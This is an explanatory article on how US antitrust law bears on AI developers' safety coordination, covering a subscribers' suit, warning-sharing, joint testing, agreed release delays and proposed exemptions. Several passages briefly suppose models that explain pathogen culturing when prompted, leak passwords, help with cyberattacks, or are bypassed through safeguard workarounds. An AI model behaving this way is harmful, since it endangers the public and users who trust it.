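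The case had barely begun by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, describes the complaint but no ruling, and there was no public sign of one by early December.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Several executives can welcome the same essay without promising each other anything. Press accounts of the complaint mention no agreed date, no limit on computing and no penalty for a company that didn't comply.

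Private talks between the companies might give the plaintiffs more evidence. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal. Nothing public suggests that the three discussed slowing down, but if the judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for the companies' emails.

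The AI subscribers also need to show that the agreement hurt them. In a separate case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims by consumers who said that Google's default search deals had held back innovation. Legal 500 reports that those consumers had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the deals. The AI subscribers would similarly have to describe the better chatbot they would otherwise have had, and METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up won't help them.

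### How the law sorts agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effects. The main examples are agreements to fix prices, divide customers, rig bids or cut output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have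 achieved the same benefit.

The choice between the two methods usually decides the case. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a joint cut in output, because the companies would be limiting the quality or pace of what they produce.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The complaint against the AI companies uses much the same reasoning.

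The 1978 ruling may limit the rule of reason too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the slowdown question to a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them thought the ruling arguably stops courts from weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit. A developer could still argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, since they don't want an assistant that leaks their passwords. It would have more trouble defending joint testing on the grounds that it protects people who never bought the product.

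Successful plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost. Suppose an illegal agreement cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for six months. Their loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies that made the agreement.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began in 1984 as a law on joint research, reduces this risk. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, which is $120 million in the example. The government then publishes the partners' names and a general description of their plans, so outsiders learn a little about a deal that might otherwise stay secret.

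Joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research results can qualify. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' own separate research, as a promise to slow their own training would. Holland & Knight calls the existing legal protections only partial.

### Reporting a vulnerability

Sharing technical safety findings is probably the legally safest kind of cooperation. For example, OpenAI might send Anthropic a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to culture a pathogen. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, the federal antitrust enforcers, said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, but not prices, costs or business plans.

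The main danger is telling a competitor more than it needs to know. Anthropic needs the prompt that triggers a fault, but if OpenAI adds that it will hold back its next model until April to fix the fault, it has also disclosed its release date.

### Testing a rival's model

A company that tests a competitor's model learns much more about that competitor than one that only receives a warning. Still, according to Mondaq, enforcers seem to think existing law can allow joint testing if it is reasonably necessary for a goal such as safety. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic and their later draft contract seem fairly safe from legal challenge by that standard, because both were limited to models already on sale.

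Musk's plan for review before release is riskier, because testers would learn roughly when a competitor planned to launch. The companies could limit this risk by using a separate team that reports only safety failures and has no contact with product planners.

The developer also has to decide for itself whether to release a model. If Google warns Anthropic that a new Claude model helps with cyberattacks, and Anthropic then delays it, Anthropic has made its own choice. But if the two had promised beforehand to obey each other's warnings, they would have agreed to restrict their releases.

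### Agreeing on a common safety test

A shared test carries little legal risk if anyone can run it and passing is optional. Amodei's essay goes further and proposes checkpoints. As Holland & Knight describes them, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to meet agreed alignment requirements before its developer could train it further or release it. A developer whose model failed would have to hold it back because its competitors had agreed that it should.

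Courts usually judge product standards by the rule of reason, and one of the Chamber's contributors thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with AI safety under current law. But the people who vote on a standard may have products to protect. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. The research Act now gives some protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies taking part. If developers set a pass mark together, it would be better if the voters included people with no model to sell.

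### Agreeing to delay releases

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to release more capable models before July, a court might well hold the agreement illegal per se. They would face a similar risk if they jointly limited their computing power or their use of AI to improve AI, both of which Amodei suggested. Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat the companies very differently if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable.

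The outcome is uncertain. Judges are reluctant to condemn outright a kind of agreement they have rarely seen, so they might use the rule of reason. The companies would then need to show that the delay made their products better, and that delaying separately couldn't have improved them as much.

A developer may announce a pause and hope that others follow. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement, even if they all stop in the same week. But if one tells a rival "We'll stop if you do" and the rival accepts, they have made an agreement.

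### What rivals already share

The most formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats (such as groups trying to misuse a model) and "capabilities of concern" (abilities that could cause large-scale harm).

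The first two categories resemble the sharing that the 2014 statement covered. The third is more delicate, because competitors who are warned that a model has become dangerously good at hacking also learn how good it is. The Forum could deal with this by sharing the test and describing the danger without naming the model or giving its release date. The agreement's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it works this way or how many warnings members have sent.

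OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also reportedly worked together to stop Chinese organisations copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, declined to discuss that effort but said his team monitored the AI industry. He wanted the United States to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information.

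Even less is known about the safety talks that Lehane described in September, which he compared to airlines helping each other on safety. The comparison works well for warnings, because an airline can tell its competitors about a cracked part without agreeing to fly fewer planes, but it doesn't justify an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

### Do they need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate the developers' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, and Lehane said the three companies didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety. These positions are compatible if OpenAI means sharing warnings and Amodei means agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

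With a waiver, the Justice Department or the FTC can promise not to sue, but it can't stop subscribers from suing. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that officials' approval of a scheme doesn't make it immune from antitrust law. Courts may find an agency's guidance persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but an exemption has to come from Congress.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff text was already in it. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November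 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it isn't publicly clear whether the exemption has survived. As described, it would protect companies that share warnings, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opposes any exemption and answered such proposals with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants companies that design agents recklessly to pay for the damage, which would give each company its own reason to be careful.

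The Trump administration has also been sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies want to keep out new competitors. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion and added that Trump would set AI policy. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

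Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said any leading developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). The department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. They may have gone to Woodward after his remarks, or only to the FTC. A broad exemption is not what Amodei requested in his essay.

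### Where the lawyers disagree

Few antitrust specialists want a special exemption. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing law can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Similarly, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Holland & Knight, another law firm, is more cautious and thinks legislation may be important for agreements on the pace of AI development.

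Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned project. One said existing principles were enough but conceded that, without an exemption, fear of lawsuits might discourage useful cooperation. Another wanted AI regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they wouldn't put safety first. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

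Guidance also depends on the agencies that write it, and one contributor wished for more confidence in the current ones. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 blog post by aicentral, reported that the Trump administration had consulted on new guidelines but not issued any. *The Prompt* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, also described the revision as under way that month. A developer can still ask the agencies about a specific plan, though one panellist stressed the need for prompt replies.

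### Smaller developers and unsent warnings

Common standards could shut out smaller developers even if nobody intends it. If an agreed set of safety tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026, but 10% of a year's sales for a company with annual sales of $50 million. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who has a commercial interest too, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

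Access to shared safety work can cause a similar problem. aicentral points to Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members exchange technical information and got exclusive access to Mythos Preview. Limiting access may be sensible for a model that can break into networks, but it also gave members a powerful tool that their competitors couldn't buy.

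Small developers shouldn't be exempt from every test, because their models can be dangerous too. But a rule should exclude a model only for failing a test, not because its developer couldn't afford one. Public funding for the tests would help, as would letting a government institute set the pass mark.

The evidence that fear of legal trouble stops useful warnings is weaker. Irregular passed on its warning quickly in July, and the reason Google gave for staying silent in public was unrelated to antitrust. No developer has publicly described a specific warning that its lawyers blocked. Such cases would be hard to spot, because an engineer whose lawyer says no probably won't send the message.

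Fear of an antitrust suit is a much more plausible obstacle to an agreed slowdown than to sharing warnings. Companies that agree to slow down run a real risk of losing in court, so an exemption would make the most difference there. But such an agreement could also harm customers the most, so there is a good case for making companies get permission from Congress first. They could start sharing warnings under the existing rules and request a business review letter for anything doubtful.

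Congress could also require developers to report incidents to the government. Lau and colleagues describe a bill that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking in November to expand such reporting. Filing a required report involves no agreement with a rival, and the government could pass the warning on to companies too small to be invited to the three-company talks.
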